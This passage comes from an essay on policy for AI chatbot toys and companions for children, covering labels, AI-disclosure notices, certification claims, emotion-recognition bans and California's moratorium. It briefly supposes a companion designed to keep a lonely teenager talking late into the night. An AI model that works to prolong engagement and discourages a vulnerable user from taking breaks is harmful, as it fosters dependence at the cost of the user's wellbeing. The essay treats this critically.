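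Rules could also require product labels. A warning that "this toy cannot synchronise with your child's brain" would be true of every toy, so it would not help parents choose between them. It could also frighten parents about ordinary play, as the headlines about video calls and brain development did. SB 243 already requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A more useful label would state whether the toy records conversations, how long a child can use it before it stops, and what it does if a child talks about being hurt.

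Even a plain notice that the user is talking to an AI has limits. Adults feel less heard when they know an AI wrote the reply, which may help prevent dependence but may also make the chatbot less comforting. Young children may not understand the notice. The five- and six-year-olds who made up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon on a screen, varied in how much they believed it could see and hear.

A company might go further and advertise a product as "synchrony-certified". Since the product has no brain, the certificate would have to be based on something else, such as how similarly different users' brains respond to it. This similarity rises when people pay closer attention, so the most captivating products would score best. A companion designed to keep a lonely teenager talking late into the night could score higher than one that suggested going to bed. By contrast, California's new law requires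 companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks.

A company could also easily obtain such a certificate by chance. If it analysed its recordings in 20 independent ways, it would have about a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if its product had no effect. A certifying body would have to choose the measure, the frequency band and the comparison group in advance, and synchrony researchers haven't agreed on any of them.

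A product that tried to raise synchrony during use would need sensors on the user. Illinois bars therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states, and the EU bans most AI that infers emotions from biometric data in schools and workplaces. A synchrony headset for pupils that claimed to track their feelings could therefore be illegal in the EU even if it worked.

### The precautionary case for young children

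The case for acting before the evidence is complete is strongest for babies and toddlers. Their brains are developing quickly, any harm might last, and researchers can't ethically raise some of them with machines to find out. Babies have always managed without talking toys, so waiting a few years should do them little harm.

California has acted on similar worries. Governor Newsom signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon. A temporary ban fits the argument because it rests on a lack of knowledge, which researchers can reduce in four years. But the developmental case is much stronger for a one-year-old than for a 15-year-old, so the age limit extends well beyond what that case supports.

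The argument for a moratorium depends on both the size of the possible harm and its probability. Suppose a talking toy would give a child 3 points of benefit over four years, but might do lasting harm worth 100 points. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of harm is above 3%, so two people who put it at 1% and 5% will disagree about the moratorium.

Synchrony findings only slightly raise the probability that talking toys harm infants, and they don't show how much time with a toy would interfere with an infant's contact with its parents. Ten minutes with a talking bear while a parent cooks may do no harm to a baby who spends the rest of the day with that parent. The risk is much greater if the bear is the baby's main company.

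Critics reasonably reply that almost any new product might harm children in some way nobody has yet detected. If that possibility were enough for a ban, picture books and baby monitors would have been banned too. Waiting also has significant drawbacks for some families. A toddler whose parents are ill or overworked may hear little conversation, and Suskind thinks AI might open young children's "social gate". Kim's study suggests that a parent who joins in can help a child make sense of a chatbot, so a rule requiring supervised use might keep some of the benefit.

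Young children depend on adults in concrete ways, so rules to protect them would not rest on a vague possibility of harm, which critics rightly say is not enough. A toddler can't notice that a toy is giving bad advice, complain about it or go and find a friend instead. Families with the least time are also the most likely to use a talking toy as a substitute for company, so the children who might gain most from one could also lose most.

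A moratorium won't reduce the uncertainty by itself, because toys that nobody may sell are harder to study. California's four-year moratorium will be useful only if researchers can test the toys in small, supervised trials with parents present, and record how much the parents talk to their children.
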